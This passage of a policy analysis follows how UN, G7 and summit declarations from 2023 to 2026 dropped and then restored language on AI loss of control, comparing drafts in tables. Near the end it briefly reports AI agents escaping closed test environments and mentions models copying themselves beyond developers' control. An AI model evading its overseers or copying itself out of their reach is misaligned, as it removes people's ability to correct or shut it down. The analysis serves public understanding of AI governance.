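Both resolutions apply only to AI "in the non-military domain". Leaving out military AI made agreement easier, because governments disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons and their diplomats were already discussing them in a separate forum in Geneva. The advisers counted 120 countries in favour of a new treaty. Military AI had taken up a large part of the Security Council meeting, where Zeng had insisted that people must always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

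The limit to civilian systems does not explain why governments left out loss of control, because a civilian system could escape its developers' control as easily as a military one. The limit does exclude war, which experts in the advisers' survey would have considered the more serious omission over the following 18 months. In that survey, 75% were concerned about AI in armed conflict and 42% about unintended autonomous actions. Governments can reply that they were dealing with military AI elsewhere.

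### Drafting the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is a broader agreement, covering internet access, data and human rights online as well as AI. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and wrote the drafts. Their zero draft of April 2024 proposed an international scientific panel on AI, a yearly global dialogue on governing it and a new UN office for digital technology, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. The South Centre (2024), a research organisation of developing countries, described the proposed panel as an early warning system.

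The AI objective changed twice between April and mid-July.

| Version | Wording of the AI objective |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | "govern emerging technologies, including AI, for humanity" |
| First revision, 15 May | "enhance international governance of emerging technologies, including AI, for the benefit of humanity" |
| Third revision, 11 July | "enhance international governance of Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of humanity" |

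Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) recorded the first change, from a promise to govern to a promise to improve governance. A government can more easily claim to have kept the weaker promise. The second change, which appears in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), narrowed the objective to AI alone.

References to risk also became less prominent. In the second paragraph of the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments would have declared that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us" and promised to anticipate and mitigate risks. "Missed use" means failing to benefit from a technology, so the sentence already gave danger and lack of access equal weight. In the first revision, from May 2024, the second paragraph was about closing digital divides and the needs of countries with few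 resources. In the third paragraph of the adopted text, governments still acknowledged that new technologies bring risks for humanity, some of them not yet fully known, but they did not name loss of control.

Sweden and Zambia put the third revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would be considered agreed unless someone objected by a deadline in mid-July. More than ten governments and groups objected, including the United States, the EU, Russia and the G77, the main group of developing countries. Western governments opposed the chapters on AI and data and the proposed new institutions, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from DENIC, Germany's internet registry. Civil society groups complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that they could not comment on the text because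 negotiators had not published it.

A fourth revision failed in the same way at the end of August. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reported that this time Russia and some G77 members, including India, Eritrea and Iran, objected mainly to the text's references to human rights and its condemnation of internet shutdowns. In that revision the drafters had already changed the statement that internet governance "must remain" global and open to say that it would "continue to be" so. The DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's addressing system, judged the new wording "slightly watered down, but good enough".

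World leaders adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisers published their final report. The report therefore came too late to influence the wording, although the advisers had issued an interim version the previous December. Governments kept both the scientific panel and the global dialogue in the text, and left the panel's terms of reference to later negotiations. Guterres and his advisers had both cited the IPCC as a model, but the Compact doesn't mention it, so governments had not committed themselves to the IPCC's procedures. The panel's task was still similar to the IPCC's work on climate change, as it was meant to promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities.

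### Why the extreme risks are missing

At Bletchley, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and the United States had all accepted wording on extreme risks, and the United States could have proposed it as agreed language for its own resolution. The known objections to the Compact concerned institutions, data, human rights and the internet, and there is no public sign that anyone broke silence over loss of control. Perhaps 193 governments still could not have agreed on wording about extreme risks. The UN adopts most such texts by consensus, the Compact shows how easily a few governments could hold one up, and Russia had told the Security Council that the unknowns about AI far outnumbered the knowns. Opposition may have been so predictable that nobody proposed such wording, but in that case the drafters, rather than the negotiators, left the subject out.

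Most governments may instead have thought that unequal access was the greater problem. The advisers found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries had joined all of them. The first decision in both resolutions is to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The Chinese-led text also calls poverty "the greatest global challenge for sustainable development", wording that the UN had used for years. The number of sponsors is consistent with this explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because governments have little reason not to sponsor a non-binding text that offers help to developing countries.

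A concern with access explains what the texts emphasise better than it explains what they omit, because governments can mention more than one problem. At Bletchley they listed both the needs of developing countries and catastrophic harm. The poorer members of the Security Council did not avoid catastrophic harm in 2023 either. Mozambique told the Council that the resources needed for AI were unevenly distributed, and it also proposed the conditional treaty on existential risk.

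The sponsors' aims may matter more than either explanation allows. The United States consulted more than 120 countries on its resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, and it was already discussing frontier risks with its allies in the G7 and at the summits. A text about development could attract far more co-sponsors than one about losing control of technology that American companies were building. Discussing development at the UN and frontier risks elsewhere would be sensible if every country took part in both discussions, but the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministers' statement. The UN resolutions were therefore the main AI texts that these countries had helped to adopt, and they contained no agreed language on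 loss of control.

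## Summit and G7 statements of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a summit statement in Paris that uses the word "risk" only once, in a sentence about "information integrity". A year later, 87 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not use the word at all. Public drafts of both texts, unlike the Bletchley draft, contain no language about catastrophic harm that negotiators could have softened. The subject was either never included or removed before the earliest drafts that outsiders have seen.

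### One risk in the Paris statement

France hosted the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduces a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January. On 7 February, EU officials sent member governments another copy of the draft, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final text and a list of its signatories.

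The passage on risk is the same in all three versions. Governments "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They also do not mention the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then, or the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which came out within days of the leaked draft.

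The EU copy has two passages that are in neither the leaked draft nor the final text. One is a footnote that limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The other is a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which replaces one noting discussions in other international forums. Some government may have asked for these changes and then agreed to drop them, but neither concerns how dangerous AI is.

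Eleven days before the summit, the January draft already described the discussions there in the past tense. Governments often write a meeting's conclusions in advance. The final statement kept mistakes from the January draft, such as "though" for "through", so governments probably did little close editing after that draft.

Information integrity was a defensible choice if governments wanted to name only one risk, because more experts in the UN advisers' 2024 survey were worried about damage to information than about any other harm. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) welcomed the reference to information integrity, noting that the previous year's declaration had lacked one, but complained that governments had promised no concrete measures. eTrade for all saw a shift from long-term risks towards short-term ones, such as those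 to jobs and consumer protection, and pointed to the call to avoid market concentration, which it classed as a medium-term risk. The statement covers these issues, but mostly as aims rather than as dangers to prevent.

Leaving out malicious use is harder to defend. Malicious use was the most common worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, and most of the UN advisers' experts shared it. A government that doubts machines will ever escape human control can still worry about a terrorist using a chatbot to make a pathogen.

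### Why the organisers changed the subject

France had renamed the event the "AI Action Summit" and widened its focus to innovation and economic opportunity, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from RUSI, a British defence research institute. The article says discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Researchers and companies presented work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the new expert report was discussed in a back room. Another RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, adds that the programme had no session where companies could report on the frameworks they had promised at Seoul.

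Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer. Her claim that there was no evidence was too strong. The expert report also called loss of control hypothetical, but it cited some early test results, and it covered misuse, for which the evidence was better.

France also had an economic motive. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and that the EU presented its own €200 billion plan. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described the event as a showcase for French companies such as Mistral, and noted that a former French digital minister had co-founded Mistral. Macron also called for "rules" and a "framework of trust", but he may have wanted rules on privacy or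 false information and still seen no reason to discuss extinction in front of investors.

### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could hold back the industry, and that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety". But the Paris statement contains no regulation and very little about safety. Transformer predicted before the summit that Donald Trump's administration would dislike the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The final text has all three, and also mentions gender equality. That emphasis may explain the American refusal better than Vance's speech does, but this explanation rests on a journalist's forecast, not on a reason American officials gave.

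The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, also reported the second reason. That complaint is accurate, since the word "security" does not appear in the statement. However, a year later Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither national security nor governance, so its stated reasons cannot be the whole explanation unless its standards had fallen. Britain may have been reluctant to sign without the United States. When the draft leaked, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider" declining if the Americans did.

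### Negligence or good riddance

Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined" in Paris. He told the Deccan Herald that governments should at least have addressed the security concerns in the expert report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, said that governments had ignored a technology that its makers admitted could end all life on Earth.

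In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, Mark MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that governments had been right to set aside fears of extinction. He traced the phrase "AI safety" to the open letters of 2023. In his account, politicians were embarrassed to endorse these fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted a vague term that could also cover practical dangers. He argued that the fears then distracted attention from risks that evaluators could already test for, namely help with chemical or biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He wanted Britain and the United States to sign the summit statement to make the shift away from extinction permanent. He approved when Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute after the summit, though he hoped that bias would not be neglected.

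MacCarthy's argument is stronger as a criticism of the Bletchley Declaration than as a defence of the Paris statement. The Paris statement omits two of his three practical dangers, weapons and cyberattacks, so governments did not replace speculative risks with the ones he considers real. The Bletchley Declaration was the better text by his own standard, because it named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and its sentence on catastrophic harm covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

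Russell and Tegmark could be right about the risk and still expect too much from a declaration. No Paris text could have made a model safer by itself, and the institutes in Britain and the United States kept testing. But governments had set themselves a deadline at Seoul for work on thresholds, and they could have openly postponed it in one sentence. Because they omitted the subject, nobody had to explain why the work was unfinished.

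### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Two drafts of its declaration are public because EU officials circulated them to member governments. The draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is labelled "revised", so governments had probably argued over earlier versions. The Council sent out the second draft, with the same wording, on 13 February. The final text, which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the drafts only in spelling, grammar and the list of signatories.

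The table counts four words in the Paris and New Delhi texts, including plurals.

| Text | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Security" | "Governance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, leaked draft, 30 January 2025 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Paris, EU copy, 7 February 2025 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Paris, final text | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| New Delhi, draft of 10 February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New Delhi, draft of 13 February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
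| New Delhi, final text | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Word counts are a crude measure. One of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and another is in "Trust and Safety", the internet companies' name for their content moderation departments. Still, "safety" and "governance" both disappear between the Paris and New Delhi statements, and that change is too complete to be an accident of style.

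Both uses of "security" are in one sentence. In it, governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", and of technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation".

The opening clause barely refers to danger. Governments call it important to understand "potential" security aspects, which does not imply that the aspects themselves are important. "Aspects" could cover the theft of a model, an attack on a hospital, a new pathogen or an AI agent that evades its overseers. The clause gives nobody the job of deepening this understanding, although the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, with a foreword by an Indian minister, had deepened it earlier that month. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio could both have signed the clause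 without conceding anything.

An AFP report, published by Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), made the clause sound more substantial. It described the declaration as cautious about the dangers of AI and gave misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens as examples, none of which appear in the declaration. The reporter probably meant to explain what "security aspects" might cover, but a reader would think that governments had listed these dangers.

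Most of the declaration is about access to AI, its use in science and public services, skills, and energy efficiency. Governments "take note" of several new platforms and guidelines, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages.

### Why the United States and China both signed

The day before India released the declaration, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could sign it the next day because it contains no global governance measures. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi declaration omits both, and its measures are optional or led by industry. The United States also signed a separate declaration with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

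China's reasons for signing have to be inferred. It had also signed in Paris, and in 2024 it had led the UN resolution on helping developing countries to build and use AI. The New Delhi text has the same main concern and contains two promises to respect national sovereignty or national laws. China and the United States could therefore both sign it without agreeing about AI risk, as could Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which are all on the list of signatories.

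Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that American support revealed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Russell was less critical than he had been about Paris. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was to have any at all, so that governments could build binding ones on them. The text gives little basis for binding limits on dangerous models, because it contains no sentence in which governments agree that such models exist.

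Reports give different totals of signatories for both summits, partly because some count organisations as well as countries and partly because of late additions. For New Delhi, AFP counted 86 countries, while the embassy's list has 89 signatories: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. India had held back the text for a day to collect more signatures, and another country may have joined after AFP published its count. For Paris, Canada's list has 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while Reporters Without Borders counted 62.

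### What the G7 still called a risk

The G7 met in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 and in Evian, France, in June 2026, and its digital ministers issued a declaration shortly before the Evian summit. The table compares the dangers named in these texts with the seven risks listed in the G7's 2023 code of conduct.

| Text | Dangers it names | What is missing from the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, Kananaskis, June 2025 | "Disruption and exclusion" in developing countries, pressure on energy grids, challenges to jobs | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, chain reactions; human rights, fairness and privacy remain only as values to respect |
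| Digital ministers, May 2026 | "Design flaws", cybersecurity weaknesses, misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, deceptive content, harm to children | Nuclear weapons, self-copying, chain reactions, bias |
| Leaders, Evian, June 2026 | Unspecified "potential risks", including in finance, and by implication cyberattacks | Almost everything else |

At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders used the word "risks" once, and attributed the concern to developing countries that feared missing out on AI. They referred to the 2023 code only in an annex for small businesses, where they promised to publicise the OECD's reporting scheme. They also replaced "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase the G7 and the UN had used for years, with "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The old phrase appears only in the title of an earlier action plan that they cite. Governments rarely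 drop agreed language by accident, so the removal of "safe" was presumably deliberate.

The G7 digital ministers used the new formula again in May 2026, but their text is more specific about misuse. They recognised that AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks", and named hacking and three kinds of weapon. The phrase "design flaws" could include a system with the wrong goals, but it could equally mean ordinary bugs. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) summarised the result as commitments on "AI safety", although the ministers had not used that phrase and had headed the passage "Promoting Secure AI".

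The published declaration also contains two stray closing brackets in its passage on energy, probably left over from an argument about power supplies. The passage on AI risk has none, although that could be because it was edited more carefully.

At Evian, the G7 leaders adopted nine statements, none of them mainly about AI. The longest passage on AI is a paragraph in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders acknowledge the "rapid advancement" of frontier models, ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss "opportunities and potential risks", and ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information.

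The discussion behind this paragraph was much livelier than the text. Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session. Five days before the summit ended, the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide without notice. The other governments learned that Washington could switch off systems their economies used. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported talks about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to American models.

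For most of the G7, then, access had become a security problem too. At the close of the summit, Macron told reporters that governments had to regulate frontier models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society (Macron, 2026, *G7*). He mentioned only human adversaries, not the possibility that the models themselves might escape control.

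### Loss of control returns in late 2026

That September, Canada's AI minister said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online and France issued a chair's statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement from the Japanese government's translation. The statement divides the risks of frontier models into misuse by malicious people and problems within the systems, including unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, whereas in May the same ministers had mentioned only "design flaws".

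France took responsibility for the statement's wording, as the chairs at Bletchley had for their notes, so the presence of American representatives at the October meeting does not show that the US government accepted the reference to loss of control. The boldest proposal was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to sudden developments in frontier AI. The statement lists it as an option, and the ministers did not decide whether to create it.

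On 9 November, a group of governments and companies signed a text in Paris known as the Paris Call. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focusing particularly on dangerous misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This is clearer than the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" because it identifies misalignment as a source of danger. France hosted both this meeting and the 2025 summit, which ignored the subject.

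The list of signatory governments grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither copy lists the United States, China, Germany, Italy, Google or Meta. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results, a change nobody has explained.

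In the text, the companies separately promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and when staff use a model internally. Including internal use matters because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

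*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA nevertheless thought the text was too weak. The wording supports the complaint. The shutdown promise would not cover the case people fear most, an AI system that had copied itself to someone else's servers, because the developer would no longer control it. Nor would it cover models whose weights anyone can download, which several signatories publish. The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this means little in a country without such standards. The text still did not include a threshold two and a half years after the Seoul summit.

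### Three explanations for the shift

Observers have blamed the change since 2024 on the hosts, the new American government and the larger number of countries involved. The table compares these explanations with the main texts.

| Text | Host or chair | Governments | Did the US endorse it? | Loss of control, or something close to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | Japan | G7 | Yes, under Biden | Yes, self-copying |
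| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | 28 and the EU | Yes, under Biden | Yes, vaguely |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 27 and the EU | Yes, under Biden | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | Canada | G7 | Yes, under Trump | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 87 and the EU | Yes, under Trump | No |
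| Evian leaders, June 2026 | France | G7 | Yes, under Trump | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | 9 | No | Yes |

The size of the group is the weakest explanation for these omissions. The G7 had the same seven members when it named self-copying models in 2023 and when it left them out at Kananaskis. The 28 countries at Bletchley were also a varied group that included China, India and Saudi Arabia. More signatories may still make a text blander, since 87 governments would plausibly agree on less than 28 would, and the two largest groups did leave out loss of control.

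The later texts fit the change of government in Washington well. No consensus text that Trump's administration endorsed mentions loss of control, and the subject returned most clearly in a text it did not sign. The word "safe" also disappeared from the G7's formula, and "governance" from the New Delhi declaration. Both changes match what Vance and Kratsios said in public.

The idea that France left out catastrophic risk to please the Trump administration does not fit the Paris statement. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the Seoul ministers used it in their statement, and Trump took office only ten days before the date on the leaked draft. A French official trying to please the new administration would hardly have kept the references to diversity and gender equality. The administration then refused to sign, so France did not gain its signature through the omission.

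The G7 can discuss AI risk when Trump attends. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 Charlevoix summit, which Trump attended during his first term, and found that 21 of them dealt with risks. American policy had clearly changed by 2025, so the comparison is better evidence of his second administration's priorities than of any limit on what the G7 can discuss with him present. That administration was not indifferent to danger, since it ordered two models off the market for national security reasons, but it seems to have preferred acting alone to writing about the problem with other governments.

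The host's agenda best explains why the Paris statement omits loss of control. The organisers chose the summit's title, framing and programme, Bouverot's public view was consistent with the omission, and the passage on risk did not change between the leaked draft and the final text. The New Delhi statement reflects India's priorities just as clearly. A government that wanted either text to mention loss of control would have had to persuade dozens of others to add it.

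But France's agenda changed under the same president. The summit he hosted in February 2025 did not mention loss of control, and the one he hosted in November 2026 did. By then, France had learned at Evian how much it depended on American models, and AI agents had escaped from closed test environments. The Paris Call commits its signatories to share information about "AI control incidents", which suggests that the escapes contributed to the change. The text also cites the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI, where Bengio had described the escapes.

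If the incidents were decisive, they had an effect that the expert assessments had not. Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the International AI Safety Report went from describing models as unable to undermine human control to reporting early signs of the abilities they would need to do so, while the summit declarations went from one sentence on risk to none. The governments also did not refer readers to the report, which they had commissioned themselves, and this makes the declarations harder to defend. A defender could still reply that most of the new evidence came from laboratories, that experts disagreed about what it meant, and that governments were free to hold a summit about something else.

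## Negotiating the mandate of the UN scientific panel, 2025 to February 2026

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI but left open who would choose its members and how much control governments would have over its reports. Diplomats in New York negotiated these points from January to August 2025. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, ran the talks and wrote the drafts. The UN published the drafts during the negotiations, so the changes are much easier to follow than those at Bletchley.

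The negotiations produced General Assembly resolution 79/325, in which governments asked the panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI without naming any particular risk. The panel's reporting on loss of control therefore depended on its members and the rules they followed.

### Governments inside the panel or outside it

The G77 wanted governments to have a role in the panel. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, proposed a structure "akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states to lead the work, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. In March the G77 said that the panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". The G77 did not explicitly ask for line-by-line approval in either statement, though a government plenary on the IPCC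 model could have led to it.

A government with no frontier developers and few AI researchers has good reasons to want governments to take part in the panel. If UN officials or existing scientific networks choose the experts, most may come from the countries that already dominate the field, as happens at the ozone science panel's review meetings. Taking part would also give governments a stake in the findings, as it does at the IPCC. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) predicts that government support would bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy.

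Seven civil society organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, argued the opposite in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). They warned that a committee elected by governments could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings, and that experts would have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent. But they accepted that the reports would need political support, and hoped to win it by grounding the work in human rights law. The EU likewise told the UN that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

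Technology companies also wanted to keep governments away from the text, but they wanted seats on the panel for themselves. CCIA (2025), an association of internet and technology companies, asked for mechanisms to prevent "undue political interference" and for industry representatives on the panel. The International Chamber of Commerce made a similar request, arguing that much AI expertise is in the private sector (ICC, 2025). A coalition of civil society groups wanted to exclude anyone backed by industry, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Nearly everyone could support an "independent" panel because they had different ideas about whom it should be independent from.

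Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise, the Oxford plan, in which a council of 40 governments would approve the list of experts and could amend reports by a two-thirds vote. They thought consensus among governments would be too slow for an annual report on such a fast-moving subject. Any government could publicly record its dissent in a footnote without changing the text for everyone else. The experts would follow a norm of including "all credible positions", so that readers could see how uncertain the science was. The negotiators adopted neither the council nor the footnotes.

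### From the elements paper to the resolution

The table shows how three parts of the mandate changed. The Global Dialogue is the yearly meeting on AI governance also promised in the Compact.

| Text, 2025 | Who chooses the members | What the panel may write | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Assessments at least once a year, briefs, "early warnings" | The Global Dialogue |
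| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Assessments, including one annual report | The Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments and half named by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 members | Assessments, including one annual report, and briefs | A new "Plenary on AI", twice a year |
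| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a "closed list" of 40 and the Assembly appoints them | One annual "non-prescriptive" report, including briefs | The Assembly, once a year, and the Dialogue |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with at most two members of one nationality | As before, but "evidence-based" | The Assembly, up to twice a year, and the Dialogue |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but the limit is two members from one affiliation | No change | No change |
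| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As before, with both limits | No change | No change |

Under the zero draft, the 20 experts would have controlled the reports and the 40 elected advisers would have "contributed" to them. The draft did not specify how much weight the advisers' views would carry, or what would happen if the two committees disagreed.

The first revision merged the committees into a panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes two other bodies through which the revision gave governments influence: an Independent Appointment Committee and a Plenary on AI. The Plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would elect half of the Appointment Committee, discuss the panel's work and give it input. By CADE's description, it would not have approved the panel's reports. Even this draft, the closest to the G77's plan,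 therefore gave governments less power over the text of the panel's reports than they have over the text of IPCC reports.

Three weeks later, the second revision removed both the selection committee and the Plenary. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that they had based it on governments' edits and on "bridging proposals", but did not say who had asked for each change. The changes look like a trade, since the G77 had said in March that it "strongly rejects" a selection committee, and the Plenary resembled the government body that the civil society groups had feared.

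If it was a trade, it satisfied neither side. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the second revision a "clear regression" towards a "more state-centric" appointment process. It reported that the G77 could not support the draft either, because the group wanted more help for developing countries and a leading role for governments. The complaint about appointments is debatable, because governments would have elected half of the committee that the revision dropped, while the new draft let the Secretary-General choose all the names and had the Assembly vote on his list.

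By July, delegates had gone through the zero draft five times and the first revision three times, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the fourth revision under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. The UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) links to a fifth revision, dated 1 August, so presumably at least one government objected to the fourth.

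The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), differs from the fourth revision mainly on two points. Governments restored the limit on nationality and a clause giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. They also weakened the plan for a political agreement. The third revision had provided for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, which became a "declaration" in the fourth and only "common understandings" in the final text. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) says the proposed resolution had been contentious.

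The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. The G77 joined the consensus but warned other governments not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to compromise on its core priorities, including a "strong intergovernmental framework". The United States did not request a vote on the text, although it forced one on another resolution the same morning.

### What the panel may write

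The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) included horizon scanning and "early warnings" about rapidly evolving AI among the panel's tasks. The zero draft, published less than three weeks later, contains only a request for "timely and adaptive outputs", and the resolution does not mention warnings. The panel can still warn governments in its reports, but a member who wants to publish an alarming finding quickly cannot cite an explicit duty to do so.

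The timing of the panel's work also became less clear from the second revision onwards. The first revision allowed for an annual report and separate, shorter briefs on particular themes. In the later texts, the assessments "amount to" one annual report "including thematic briefs". Read strictly, this means the panel may publish briefs only as part of that report, though a looser reading lets it issue them at any time. The strict reading would seriously handicap the panel because AI changes so fast.

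The elements paper would also have let the panel start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity, and the G77 wanted the panel to be able to commission studies. Both business associations asked the drafters to make clear that the panel would only use existing research, and the resolution limits its assessments to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". This limit is normal for a scientific assessment, but with AI it leaves the panel dependent on companies for much of the evidence about unreleased models, as the International AI Safety Report had been.

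The word "non-prescriptive" entered the text on 4 June. The IPCC has long described its reports in almost the same way, as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The word protects authors from the charge that they are making policy, and makes it easier for members who disagree about regulation to agree on findings. But a government could cite it to object to any threshold for unacceptable risk that the panel proposed. The panel could still make conditional predictions, like those the ozone scientists gave the Montreal negotiators, because these describe what would follow from a choice without recommending it.

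The phrase "evidence-based" appeared in the zero draft and the third revision but not in the second. The resolution does not define it. A panel member who agreed with Anne Bouverot that there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks could use the phrase to keep loss of control out of a report. Another member could answer that laboratory tests are evidence about what models can do and surveys are evidence about what experts believe.

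On 24 June, the drafters added "balanced geographic representation" and the limit of two members per nationality. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can therefore have at most four of the 40 seats between them. A geographically balanced panel will probably give more attention to unequal access, but not necessarily less to loss of control. In the UN advisers' 2024 survey, experts from outside the Western group were more worried about loss of control than those within it.

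Experts in the same country, or even the same university department, disagree about whether AI could escape human control, so geography does not reliably predict their views. In choosing members, the Secretary-General had to consider expertise, discipline, geography, gender and countries' levels of technological development, but he did not have to include people with different views on how dangerous AI is. His open call did invite specialists in AI safety and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

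### When the drafters excluded military AI

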